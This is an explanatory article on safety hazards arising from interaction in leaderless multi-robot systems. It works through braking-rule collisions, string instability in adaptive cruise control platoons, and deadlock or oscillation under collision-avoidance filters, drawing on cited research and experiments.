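# Safety hazards that arise from interaction in leaderless multi-robot systems

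## What a leaderless robot system is and how a hazard can belong to no single robot

A leaderless multi-robot system is a group of robots in which no robot or central computer directs the rest. Each robot senses its surroundings, may exchange messages with nearby robots, and chooses its own next movement. The group's overall behavior, such as searching a field or clearing a junction, results from these separate choices. Research on such groups grew from the early 2000s, partly inspired by ants and other social insects, and in 2014 a Harvard team demonstrated one with 1,024 small robots. These systems are attractive because they can keep working after losing a few robots, and nobody has to compute a plan for the whole group. But the group can get into a dangerous state even when every robot behaves exactly as its engineers verified it would.

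### Swarms, fleets and planned groups

A *swarm* is a leaderless group of many, usually similar, robots that act on local sensing and local messages. For example, a few dozen small robots might spread out to search a field, each steering away from its nearest neighbours. The robots in a *decentralised fleet* also decide their own motion, but they share space, software or support staff, as delivery robots on a city's pavements do. A *centrally planned group* is led by a computer, as in a warehouse where one program gives every shelf-carrying robot its route and its turn at each crossing.

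Real systems mix these forms. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, lists what connected self-driving cars draw from a common cloud: maps, models, fleet data, remote diagnostics and software updates. Such a car steers itself but still depends on a centre. Some of the cases discussed later are also only partly leaderless. The drones in a light show fly paths that a computer planned before take-off, and robotaxis rely on shared software and remote staff.

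A *policy* is the rule or trained model by which one robot turns what it senses into actions. The *joint behaviour* of a group is what happens when all the robots run their policies at once in the same place. A *hazard* is a state from which harm can follow, such as two robots too close together to stop. Engineers can check a *local property*, such as "this robot brakes whenever something comes within 1 m", from one robot's record. A *global property* is a requirement on the group, such as "every robot gets through the door within a minute", and checking it takes the records of several robots.

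### Emergence, and two kinds of harm

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the gap between the robots and the group into a formula. Take a requirement F that a system either meets or fails. Write π₁ to π_N for the policies of N robots, and π for the joint policy, which is all of them running together. A property of the group is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

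where ∧ means "and". In words: the verdict on the group differs from the verdict one gets by checking the policies one at a time and requiring every one to pass. The formula works in both directions. It also covers two robots that together lift a crate too heavy for either. For safety, the worrying direction is the one where every policy passes and the group fails.

The formula is hard to apply to a requirement such as "both robots reach their targets", because it is not obvious how to judge whether one robot meets it. Altmann and colleagues deal with this by separating the requirement the designer intends for the group from the individual requirements that stand in for it. Emergence then means that the robots meet all the individual requirements but the group fails the intended one. In their account, designers approximate once when they split the group's goal into individual goals, and again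 when they build or train a policy for each of those. They attribute emergence to the split, so it could remain even if every policy performed its own task perfectly.

In their small demonstration, two simulated agents started in two rooms joined by a single door, and each had its target in the other's room. An agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 50 for reaching its target. The researchers trained each agent without the other, as might happen with products from different vendors. Both agents took the shortest route, reached the door at the same moment, and blocked each other until the program ended the run after 30 steps. Either agent alone would have gone straight through. When the researchers made one of the trained agents take a short detour first, both reached their targets, in 13 steps on average.

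Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, make a related distinction between two kinds of harm. *Deterministic harm* has a clear chain of cause and effect that engineers can typically reproduce and often anticipate through testing before deployment, as when a brake actuator overheats and the robot does not stop in time. *Emergent harm* comes from interactions within a system that operates at scale or in an uncontrolled environment, though each robot may be working exactly as designed. Their examples are warehouse robots that each behave correctly but together deadlock, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city, and farm robots that raise yields but harm life in the soil.

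The distinction is useful, but it confuses how hard a harm is to predict with where its cause lies. The harm in the farm example could occur with only one robot. Two robots without faults can also collide in a way that is as reproducible as an overheating brake, with a cause that anyone can trace on paper. The narrower term *interaction hazard* fits such collisions better. It means a dangerous state of the group that arises from how robots affect one another and that no one can find by examining any single robot's policy alone.

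### Two robots that each stop in time

Suppose a small ground robot drives at 2 m/s and its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and braking power b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 4/4 = 1 m. The robot's rule is to brake fully as soon as anything ahead comes within 1 m. (Leave out reaction time, and count stopping at the very point of contact as a near miss. A real rule would add a margin.)

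This is a simplified version of a rule that Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved correct in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, using a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. Their full version adds distance for the delay before the robot reacts and for the speed it may gain during that delay. They proved that the modelled robot never touches a stationary obstacle in any possible run, which no amount of test driving could establish.

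Suppose two such robots drive straight at each other down a corridor. Both brake when the gap is 1 m, as the rule requires. Because they are identical, they meet in the middle after each has travelled 0.5 m. A robot that has braked over a distance d still has a speed of √(v² − 2bd), so each is moving at √(4 − 2), or about 1.4 m/s, when they collide about 0.3 s after starting to brake. Their closing speed is about 2.8 m/s, which is higher than the 2 m/s at which either would have hit a wall without braking.

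The arithmetic was correct, the brakes worked, the software ran as written, and the proof is still valid. But the proof assumes that obstacles never move, as Mitsch and colleagues state alongside the guarantee. That assumption is false in the corridor, because each robot is a moving obstacle for the other. A single robot tested on a track with a wall would pass every time.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a rule with a weaker assumption and a longer gap. This rule, *passive safety*, assumes only that no obstacle moves faster than some known speed V, and it guarantees that the robot is standing still by the time anything touches it. The robot takes v/b seconds to stop. In that time an obstacle can come V·v/b closer, so the necessary gap grows to v²/(2b) + V·v/b. With V = 2 m/s, that makes 1 + 2 = 3 m. Two robots following this rule would stop a metre apart, and Mitsch and colleagues note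 that there are no collisions if everything that moves is passively safe.

Cars that meet head-on in one lane need less room if both have a duty to brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, build this duty into Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model. The safe gap is then the sum of the two stopping distances, which is 2 m for the corridor robots, ignoring reaction time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, accordingly treats responsibility as shared when two cars drive towards each other. The 2 m gap is a metre shorter than the robots would need if only one braked, so if one fails to brake, the other is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when they meet.

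So the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 m are all correct, each under its own assumption about what else is in the corridor.

### What a check of one robot proves

Per-robot verification always has the form "if the surroundings satisfy an assumption A, the robot satisfies a guarantee G." Computer scientists call working with such conditionals *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits this approach to Amir Pnueli, who wanted to check a large system by checking its components separately.

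Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, set out what has to hold before anyone may pass from the parts to the whole. For robots, their conditions come to this:

- Each robot satisfies its G whenever its surroundings satisfy its A.
- Every robot's A is true, provided that the other robots satisfy their G's and the world outside the group behaves as expected.
- The G's of all the robots together imply the global property.

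Per-robot verification establishes only that each robot keeps its own G when its own A holds. Both robots in the corridor met this condition, but neither robot's G satisfied the other's A. Each assumed that whatever is ahead stands still, while the other guaranteed only that it would avoid stationary obstacles, which it can do while moving. A group can also fail when every assumption is true, if the G's do not together imply the global property. For example, each robot may keep to its own limit while the group exceeds a shared budget.

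Abadi and Lamport warn against reading an assumption as a restriction on the surroundings. In their example, a designer may assume that a keyboard user never presses two keys at once. The program cannot control the user's fingers, so the assumption only means that correct behaviour is no longer guaranteed if the user does. Likewise, when a robot's specification includes the assumption "obstacles are stationary", obstacles can still move, and the robot's correct behaviour is no longer guaranteed if they do.

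Safety guarantees can also conflict. RSS lets a car work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on which duties the rules impose. Suppose the rules also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle in front and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. Only a calculation over all the vehicles together could resolve the conflict, and such calculations, like proofs about many robots in general, are computationally demanding.

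### Circular assumptions, safety and liveness

Matching two robots' assumptions to each other's guarantees leads to circular reasoning, in which each robot keeps its guarantee because the other does. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when this reasoning is sound. Two programs, C and D, each hold a number that starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's number over its own. C guarantees that its number is always 0, assuming that D's is always 0, and D guarantees the same about its own number, assuming that C's is always 0. The reasoning is sound here, and both numbers stay at 0 forever.

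If we replace "is always 0" with "eventually becomes 1", C and D still satisfy their conditional guarantees, since each would copy a 1 if the other ever held one. But both numbers stay at 0, so the conclusion that both will become 1 is false.

The difference is whether a violation happens at a particular moment. A program breaks "always 0" at the moment it changes its number. The first program to do so would have broken its guarantee while its assumption was still true, which the check on that program has already ruled out. A failure to ever reach 1 happens at no particular moment, so there is no first violation to rule out and the argument doesn't work.

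This is the distinction between *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad happens, and *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually does. Circular reasoning is sound for safety properties if the specifications are strict enough. Abadi and Lamport require a guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption it rests on. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) takes much the same approach for two controllers whose specifications depend on each other. As long as one controller has kept its guarantee so far, the next step must leave the other's assumptions satisfiable, and induction from the first step extends this to every later step.

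Engineers cannot avoid this problem by dropping liveness, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as Abadi and Lamport observe. For example, a fleet with its motors off never collides. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their safe robot can still reach waypoints and get through intersections. The two agents at the door failed to satisfy liveness because neither ever arrived.

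A liveness failure can also end in a crash. Suppose each robot in the corridor guarantees that it will eventually brake if the other eventually brakes. If neither ever brakes, both satisfy the specification but can still collide.

### Whether one policy is to blame

One could object that the corridor collision does belong to one robot, or to two, because a robot that may meet other moving robots should allow for them, and a policy that treats everything ahead as a wall is a bad policy. On this view, "interaction hazard" is a polite name for a design error. Altmann and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute their own agents' problems to a specification that ignored the agents' interaction. The objection is right about the 1 m rule, which nobody should install in a corridor with other traffic.

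Finding the error still requires a fact from outside the policy. The same robot with the same software is safe in a building where nothing else moves, and an examiner who looks only at the robot sees no difference between that building and one where the robot is unsafe.

The collision also doesn't settle which robot to change. Both could adopt the 2 m rule, or both the 3 m rule. Changing only one can be enough if the change is large. If one robot brakes at 4 m while its peer keeps the old rule, the changed robot stops after a second with 1 m still between them. Its peer then faces a stationary obstacle at 1 m, so the old proof applies again. Four metres is the gap required here by Mitsch and colleagues' *passive friendly safety*, under which a robot must also leave the other party room to stop. Changing one robot to the 3 m rule would not be enough. Its peer would run into it at about 0.8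 m/s, although the changed robot would already have stopped and so would not be at fault under passive safety.

Choosing among these repairs means deciding how the robots share the duty to avoid a collision, and no robot's maker can decide that alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the parameters of RSS, such as how hard a following driver may assume the car in front will brake, because those values determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the resulting rules as contracts that every road user must respect and may rely on others to respect.

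Better modelling of peers also has a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the case of a car on a busy highway with other cars on every side. The car cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid ever being in that position only by staying in the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also accepts that in public traffic no single agent can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. A driver who prepared for the worst from everybody could not drive, so any robot that moves along a shared road or corridor relies on some assumption about its neighbours. That assumption's truth depends on the neighbours' policies, which their makers can change without touching the robot whose safety proof relies on them.

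## Following vehicles that are each stable but amplify braking as a line

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) relies on an assumption of this kind. The system measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and accelerates or brakes to hold it. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), calls a follower *locally stable* if it returns to its proper gap and speed after a disturbance while the vehicle ahead travels at constant speed. In a line of such vehicles, or *platoon*, most followers never have a constant-speed vehicle ahead, because the car they follow is still reacting to the one in front of it.

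A platoon is *string stable* if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) gives a formal definition with bounds that hold for any number of vehicles, so cars can join or leave without a new proof. String stability ensures that each car's speed swings no more than the speed of the car ahead. This is the assumption needed for the car behind, and local stability does not guarantee it.

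### Deriving the condition

Take a follower with this rule:

acceleration = k_p(gap − h·own speed) + k_v(speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

The *headway* h is the gap the car aims for, in seconds of travel. The *gains* k_p and k_v set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. Real cars add a few metres of standstill gap, which does not affect the result. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) modelled cars on sale in the United States with the same rule plus a sensor delay.

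Suppose the whole line is driving steadily and the speed of the car ahead then deviates by u. The follower's speed deviates by v, and the gap changes at the rate u − v. The Laplace transform, which turns differentiation into multiplication by a variable s, gives

s·V = k_p[(U − V)/s − hV] + k_v(U − V).

Multiplying by s and collecting terms gives the ratio of the follower's deviation to that of the car ahead:

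G(s) = V/U = (k_v s + k_p) / (s² + (k_v + k_p h)s + k_p).

When the car ahead holds its speed, the follower settles if both roots of the denominator have negative real parts. This is true of any quadratic s² + as + b with positive a and b, so any positive gains make the single vehicle stable.

For the line, suppose the first car's speed swings gently up and down at frequency ω. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, makes |G(jω)| the size of the follower's swing relative to the swing ahead. After n identical followers the swing has changed by the factor |G(jω)|ⁿ, so the line is string stable only if |G(jω)| is at most 1 at every frequency. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves

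ω² + k_p(k_p h² + 2k_v h − 2) ≥ 0.

Very slow swings make ω² as small as one likes, so the bracket itself must not be negative:

k_p h² + 2k_v h ≥ 2.

The general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for car-following models reduces to the same inequality. If h = 0, so that the car aims for a fixed distance at every speed, the left side is zero and no gains can satisfy the inequality. *A Communication Security Game on Switched Systems for Autonomous Vehicle Platoons* (2021) also finds that good tuning of ACC with constant spacing keeps each vehicle stable but cannot ensure string stability.

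### Twenty cars at one second

Let k_p = 0.25, k_v = 0.5 and h = 1 s. A single follower behind a car at constant speed is stable, and its errors shrink to about 1% of their size in 12 s. But the left side of the condition is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, less than the required 2. Amplification is greatest at about 0.28 radians per second, a swing that repeats every 22 s. At that frequency |G| is about 1.057, so each car swings 5.7% more than the car ahead. Over 20 cars, the swing grows by a factor of 1.057²⁰, to about three times its original size.

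With h = 2 s, the left side is 1 + 2 = 3, so the condition holds. The same 22-second swing now shrinks by 13% per car, leaving about 6% of it at the twentieth car. With these gains, the line becomes string stable at a headway of about 1.46 s.

A test with one follower could easily miss the problem at 1 s. If the lead car's speed swings by 1 m/s, the follower's swings by 1.06 m/s, and a difference of 6 cm/s is easy to mistake for measurement error. The result also depends on how often the lead car's speed swings. When it swings every 10 s instead of every 22 s, the follower's speed swings 19% less than the leader's, so the follower seems to calm the traffic. The amplification is even smaller in *NOVA* (2026), which extracts a driving formula from data on human drivers. The formula amplifies a 90-second swing by 0.65% per vehicle, or by a factor of 1.14 over 20 vehicles. Gunter, Janssen and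 colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that platoons of moderate size could damp some disturbances even though the fitted model of their 2015 test car was string unstable.

An engineer who knows the follower's rule can still calculate G from one car, but whether the growth matters depends on the other cars. If the same 1 s headway cars alternate with 2 s headway cars, each pair shrinks the 22-second swing by about 8% and amplifies no other frequency.

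### Track and road experiments, 2008 to 2023

Human drivers provided the first experimental evidence of such growth without an obstacle on the road. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) put 22 evenly spaced cars on a circular track 230 m around, moving at about 30 km/h. They asked the drivers only to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep their speed. On a ring, the first car follows the last, so a growing disturbance returns to where it began. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in spacing grew. Three minutes after the start, five cars were in a jam that travelled backwards round the ring at roughly 20 km/h, the speed of jams on real motorways.

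In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated this on a 260 m ring with 21 or 22 cars. Once a wave had formed, they changed how one car drove. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody else would smooth the flow on purpose. The table compares traffic in the wave with traffic during the best period under control.

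| How the one car chose its speed | Variation in speed | Heavy braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, with a target speed set from outside | −81% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained driver, with a target speed set from outside | −50% | −76% | +10% |
| Computer, using the car's own average over 38 s | −55% | −74% | −2.5% |

In the best run, heavy braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre at a target speed of 7.5 m/s. A wave returned when the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could go, and again after they switched the controller off. The largest gain thus depended on an observer who could see the whole ring. The car that relied on its own record still removed more than half of the variation, though traffic moved slightly more slowly.

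Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested traffic smoothing on a four-lane motorway near Nashville. One controlled car in one lane reduced the speed oscillations around it.

Gunter and colleagues tested whether ordinary ACC damps or amplifies braking. They drove seven 2018 car models behind a lead car for more than 1,200 miles in total, and fitted the rule above, with its delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings. All fourteen fits were string unstable by a wide margin. Even without the delay, the fitted gains give a k_p h² + 2k_v h of between about 0.3 and 0.9, while a stable line needs at least 2.

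They then tested one car model on the road. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h), all with ACC at the shortest following setting, and the lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower braked harder than the car ahead. The seventh slowed by 25 mph, an average growth of about 23% per car, and its ACC switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum speed. The mathematical model fitted to the two-car tests had shown the instability but underestimated it, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

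### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

These cars are now eight years old, and recent work has added less than expected about whole platoons of production cars. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, measured a line of 25 human-driven cars at about 39 km/h and found that disturbances faded along it. They contrast this with a simulated ACC platoon in which six stop-and-go waves formed and grew. They used a simulation, with values from the earlier work by Gunter's group, because, as they note, no large dataset of ACC platoons in natural traffic exists. Nor do disturbances always fade among human drivers. Sugiyama and colleagues' drivers produced a jam, at a density chosen to be unstable, and Korbmacher and colleagues list further experiments in which human drivers amplified disturbances.

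Electric cars might do better, because their motors respond faster and can also brake smoothly. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, reanalysed about 40 hours of European test drives and found over 85% fewer critical safety events with electric cars under ACC than with combustion cars. For the safety comparison, however, they split every platoon into leader-follower pairs, which is reasonable for comparing cars but doesn't show whether a line of electric cars is string stable.

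### What a longer headway costs

The simplest remedy is to leave more room between vehicles, but this reduces road capacity. If a car and its standstill gap take up 7 m, a lane at 30 m/s carries about 2,900 cars an hour at a headway of 1 s and about 1,600 at 2 s. Other drivers also move into large gaps.

A longer headway helps only if the gains stay the same. At its longest setting, the car from the platoon test kept a headway of about 2 s, but its fitted gains were much weaker than at the shortest setting. With those gains, the condition would require about 5 s, or 150 m at motorway speed. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses of commercial systems to manufacturers prioritising comfort and smooth driving. Passengers feel every firm correction in their own car, but softer corrections make drivers further back brake harder.

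Raising the gains also has limits, because engines and brakes take time to respond. This delay matters most in short-headway systems, and radio communication can partly compensate for it.

### Messages between vehicles

In *cooperative* adaptive cruise control (CACC), each car also tells those behind it what it is doing. Suppose the follower adds k_a times the acceleration of the car ahead to its own, with k_a between 0 and 1 and no delay in the message. The same derivation then gives

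k_p h² + 2k_v h ≥ 2(1 − k_a).

Setting k_a = 0.5 lowers the right side from 2 to 1. This is below the left side of 1.25 for a 1 s headway, so the line becomes string stable. The follower can brake before a speed difference builds up.

Road tests support this. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 comparison by Milanés and Shladover, in which four cars were string unstable under ACC and string stable under CACC. A 2010 test reduced the headway to 0.6 s, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2 s. Cars that exchange messages still need some headway. In simulations with an aggressive driving cycle, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances grew along the line at a headway of 0.2 s but not above 0.4 s. The larger drawback is that both cars need compatible equipment, and Korbmacher and colleagues expect wide adoption to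 require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation.

A robot convoy shows how thin the margin can be. Dutta, Abolfazli and Charalambous (2025), in *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning*, ran four small wheeled robots in a line, with the third and fourth each using messages from the two robots ahead. Their sufficient condition for string stability is

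h ≥ 2(τ + Δ)/(2rk_a + 1),

where τ is the lag of the drive (0.9 s), Δ the message delay (0.05 s), r the number of robots each one listens to, and k_a the gain on differences in acceleration. The minimum came to 0.719 s, and they chose 0.78 s. The robots followed one another stably, although their spacing errors did not match the simulation. By the same formula, a message delay of about 0.13 s would use up the whole margin.

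If the acceleration messages stop, k_a is effectively zero and the formula gives 1.9 s, more than twice the headway the robots were keeping. Without messages, the cars in the worked example need 1.46 s instead of 1 s, so at 30 m/s each must drop back by a further 14 m, and the twentieth car must end up about 280 m further behind the leader. The followers can open those gaps only by slowing down, when the line has already started to amplify braking.

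Messages are also more likely to be lost in a long line, where amplification does the most damage. Dutta and colleagues saw more lost packets and longer delays once more than three robots shared their network. They left the effect of those losses on the convoy to later work. A safer design would respond to a missing message by gently widening the gap before the car has anything to brake for.

### When the growth leads to a collision

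A growing disturbance causes congestion as long as every car has enough room and braking power to follow its rule. The drop in speed deepens until some cars stop. On the Japanese ring, the resulting jam stayed the same size as it travelled backwards, because cars left at its front while others joined at its back. The disturbance becomes a collision hazard when the rule requires more braking than a car can deliver, or when the gap closes before the car has slowed enough.

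In the worked example, the cars travel at 30 m/s with a 1 s headway, so each gap is about 30 m. If the lead car's speed swings by 1 m/s at the worst frequency, the twentieth car's gap shrinks by about 4 m, which is unpleasant but safe. With a swing of 5 m/s at the same frequency, the gap shrinks by about 20 m and the twentieth car has to brake at more than 4 m/s². If its cruise control is limited to gentler braking, it will come even closer to the car ahead, although, as with the two corridor robots, nothing in its own software has failed.

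String stability alone does not rule out a collision, because a lead car may brake harder than its followers can. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter condition, *overdamped* string stability, which also requires that followers never overshoot and guarantees collision avoidance in car-following. The example with h = 2 s just meets this condition. There G simplifies to 0.5/(s + 0.5), and the gap always equals the follower's speed times two seconds, so it cannot reach zero while the follower is moving. This too assumes that the brakes can deliver whatever braking the rule requires.

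There is suggestive evidence that commercial ACC can be dangerous. In some simulations by Gunter and colleagues, the gap between two cars fell to zero, but they caution that their model leaves out the emergency braking that real cars have. Their road test suggests another risk, because the ACC handed control back to a driver in the middle of the sharpest braking in the whole line. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2019 trial in which seven cars covered almost 500 km of public road. Platoons of more than three or four cars became so unstable that oscillations created a risk of collision.

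One recent design allows amplification along the line but limits the line's length. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over strict string stability, for short platoons that pull away from traffic lights behind a human driver. It simulates 30 vehicles to find where the amplification reaches physical or safety limits, and bases the maximum platoon length on the growth in demand on the engine and brakes. Such a limit works only if something counts the vehicles. Cars with ordinary ACC measure only the gap to the car ahead, so they can form a line of any length without detecting it.

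## Collision avoidance that keeps robots apart and leaves them stuck

Unlike a car in a lane, which mainly has to regulate the gap to the car ahead, a robot on an open floor or in the air can meet others from any direction. Each robot runs a program for its task, such as fetching a shelf. Engineers often leave that program unchanged and add a second one that corrects its commands when a collision is close. Some of these corrections are mathematically proven to keep the robots from ever coming too close. The proofs do not cover whether the robots reach their destinations, and in some arrangements they provably never do.

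### A filter on each robot's commands

A *control barrier function* is a quantity h, calculated from the state of the robots, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robots may let h fall, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts positive and the condition always holds, h stays above its starting value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

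A filter enforces the condition by replacing each command from the task program with the closest command that satisfies the condition. When other robots are far away, the original command passes through unchanged. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt developed such filters for groups of robots in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017), starting with a version that corrects all the robots' commands together.

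Take two robots whose centres are a distance d apart and must stay at least D apart. A suitable function is h = d² − D². If the robots approach each other at speeds a₁ and a₂, then d shrinks at a₁ + a₂ and h falls at 2d(a₁ + a₂). The condition becomes

a₁ + a₂ ≤ γh/(2d).

In a leaderless group neither robot can set the other's speed, so each takes half of the allowance and keeps its own approach speed at or below γh/(4d). If both do so, the pair satisfies the condition. Each robot relies on the other to stay within its half, and this circular reasoning is sound because staying apart is a safety property.

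This function suits robots whose speed can change instantly. For robots with limited acceleration, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) limits the closing speed to √(2(α₁ + α₂)(d − D)), where α₁ and α₂ are the two acceleration limits. For the corridor robots of the first section, which close at 4 m/s and can each brake at 2 m/s², d − D must be at least 2 m, the same distance RSS requires when both cars brake. A robot that can accelerate three times as hard as its neighbour gets three quarters of the allowance and does three quarters of the braking when the pair has to brake.

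### Two robots meet head-on

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other, each with its goal behind the other. Their speeds can be set directly, D is 1 m, γ is 1 per second, and both task programs propose 1 m/s. The filters start to slow the robots when they are about 4.2 m apart. At 2 m, h is 3 and each robot may approach at up to 0.375 m/s. At 1.1 m, the limit is about 0.05 m/s.

While both robots drive at the cap, h falls by 63% every second. If they start 2 m apart, they are within about 1 cm of the 1 m limit after 5 s, and within a tenth of a millimetre after 10 s. In the mathematical model they never quite stop, but real motors would stop much sooner. The robots then stand 1 m apart without having reached their goals.

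The robots don't turn because the task program commands them to drive straight ahead, and the smallest change that makes this command safe is to slow down. The filter therefore only reduces their forward speed, and because the situation is the same on the left and the right, nothing in the calculation favours turning either way.

A test of one robot could reveal part of this, because a single robot with the same kind of filter also halts in front of a post that stands exactly between it and its goal. But a tester would have to place the post on that line, and the test would not show how often the robot's neighbours will get in its way.

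### When deadlock is certain

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) proved in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that the head-on robots always get stuck. They define a robot as deadlocked when its filtered command is zero before it reaches its goal. In their model, the task program's command is a speed proportional to the distance from the goal, and the two robots may differ in how strongly they react and how far they have to go. At first neither filter acts. Then one robot's filter slows it down, later the other's does too, and the distance between the robots converges to D. Making one robot more aggressive changes when the filters start to act, but the robots still stop.

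They also proved the result for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with its goal on the far side of the centre. The robots move inwards in a shrinking triangle and stop when its sides have length D.

Grover and colleagues interpret deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the push from neighbours at the minimum distance D exactly cancels the pull of the robot's goal. A stuck robot therefore has at least one neighbour at that distance. With three robots, this means that either all three pairs are at distance D or exactly two are.

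The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the size of the group. If arrangements are distinguished by which robots are at distance D from which others, there are 4 for three robots and 18 for four. The researchers' lower bound for N robots, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives about two million for ten, which is too many to write a separate escape manoeuvre for each.

These proofs don't establish how often deadlock occurs in practice. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, showed that the deadlocked states of two robots have measure zero, so a randomly chosen state has zero probability of being deadlocked. In experiments, sensor noise made two wheeled robots so hard to align perfectly that the researchers had to start them in a simulated deadlock. But three robots did get stuck in an experiment, and a person had to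 free them.

Robots can still deadlock even if the starting positions that cause deadlock have measure zero, because robots rarely start from random positions. Warehouse aisles and docking bays line them up symmetrically, and narrow passages can keep them stuck after the symmetry is broken.

### Two robots dodge at once

Other avoidance methods choose a direction as well as a speed. A *velocity obstacle* is the set of velocities that would lead a robot into a collision with another robot if the other robot kept its present velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside this set, which works well when the other robot does keep its velocity.

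If both robots use the method, they can oscillate. Suppose two robots meet head-on and need a relative sideways speed of 0.4 m/s to miss each other. Each calculates as if the other will hold its course, so both swerve right at 0.4 m/s, and together they produce twice the necessary speed. At the next update, each robot measures the other's swerve, calculates that it is enough to avoid a collision, and returns to its straight course. Now they are heading for a collision again. Snape, Guy and colleagues (2010) explain in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents* that predicting the other robot's path from its current velocity does not account for that robot's reaction.

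Robots can also dodge to the same side of the corridor, as pedestrians sometimes do. They are then still in each other's way, and if both switch sides at the same moment, they may block each other again.

Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), stop the first kind of oscillation by splitting the swerve between the two robots. Each robot changes its velocity to the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each swerves at 0.2 m/s, for the necessary total of 0.4 m/s. Neither robot returns to its straight course, because the other's 0.2 m/s alone would not prevent a collision.

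Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a later method by van den Berg and colleagues, makes the division more exact. For each neighbour, the robot calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and makes at least half of that change. Of the velocities that meet this condition for every neighbour, it picks the one closest to its preferred velocity. The two robots in a pair calculate the same change with opposite signs, so they normally swerve to opposite sides of the corridor.

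Noise can still make two robots choose conflicting sides for passing each other. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, deals with this by making a robot do all the avoiding if it tries to pass on the unexpected side. A robot that passes on the expected side may rely on the other robot to do half.

Grover and colleagues cite 2018 simulations by Douthwaite and colleagues in which robots using velocity-obstacle methods deadlocked when they were arranged symmetrically.

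### One robot does half and the other does nothing

As with shared braking under RSS, dividing the duty to avoid a collision is risky if only one robot does its part. In the earlier barrier function example, the second machine might keep driving at 0.5 m/s whatever happens. It could be a forklift with a human driver, or a robot from another maker that follows a different rule.

At a distance of 1 m, the first robot's cap reaches zero and it stops, but the other vehicle keeps coming. Below 1 m, h is negative, and the first robot's half of the condition makes it back away, slowly at first and then faster. Its retreat would match the other's 0.5 m/s only when their centres were 0.41 m apart. If both are round and 0.5 m across, they collide before that, when their centres are 0.5 m apart.

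If the first robot had been fully responsible for avoiding the collision, it would have limited its approach speed to the full allowance, γh/(2d), minus the other robot's speed. It would have stopped when they were 1.62 m apart and then backed away, keeping the distance from ever dropping below 1 m. To do this, it must be able to measure the other robot's speed and have free space behind it.

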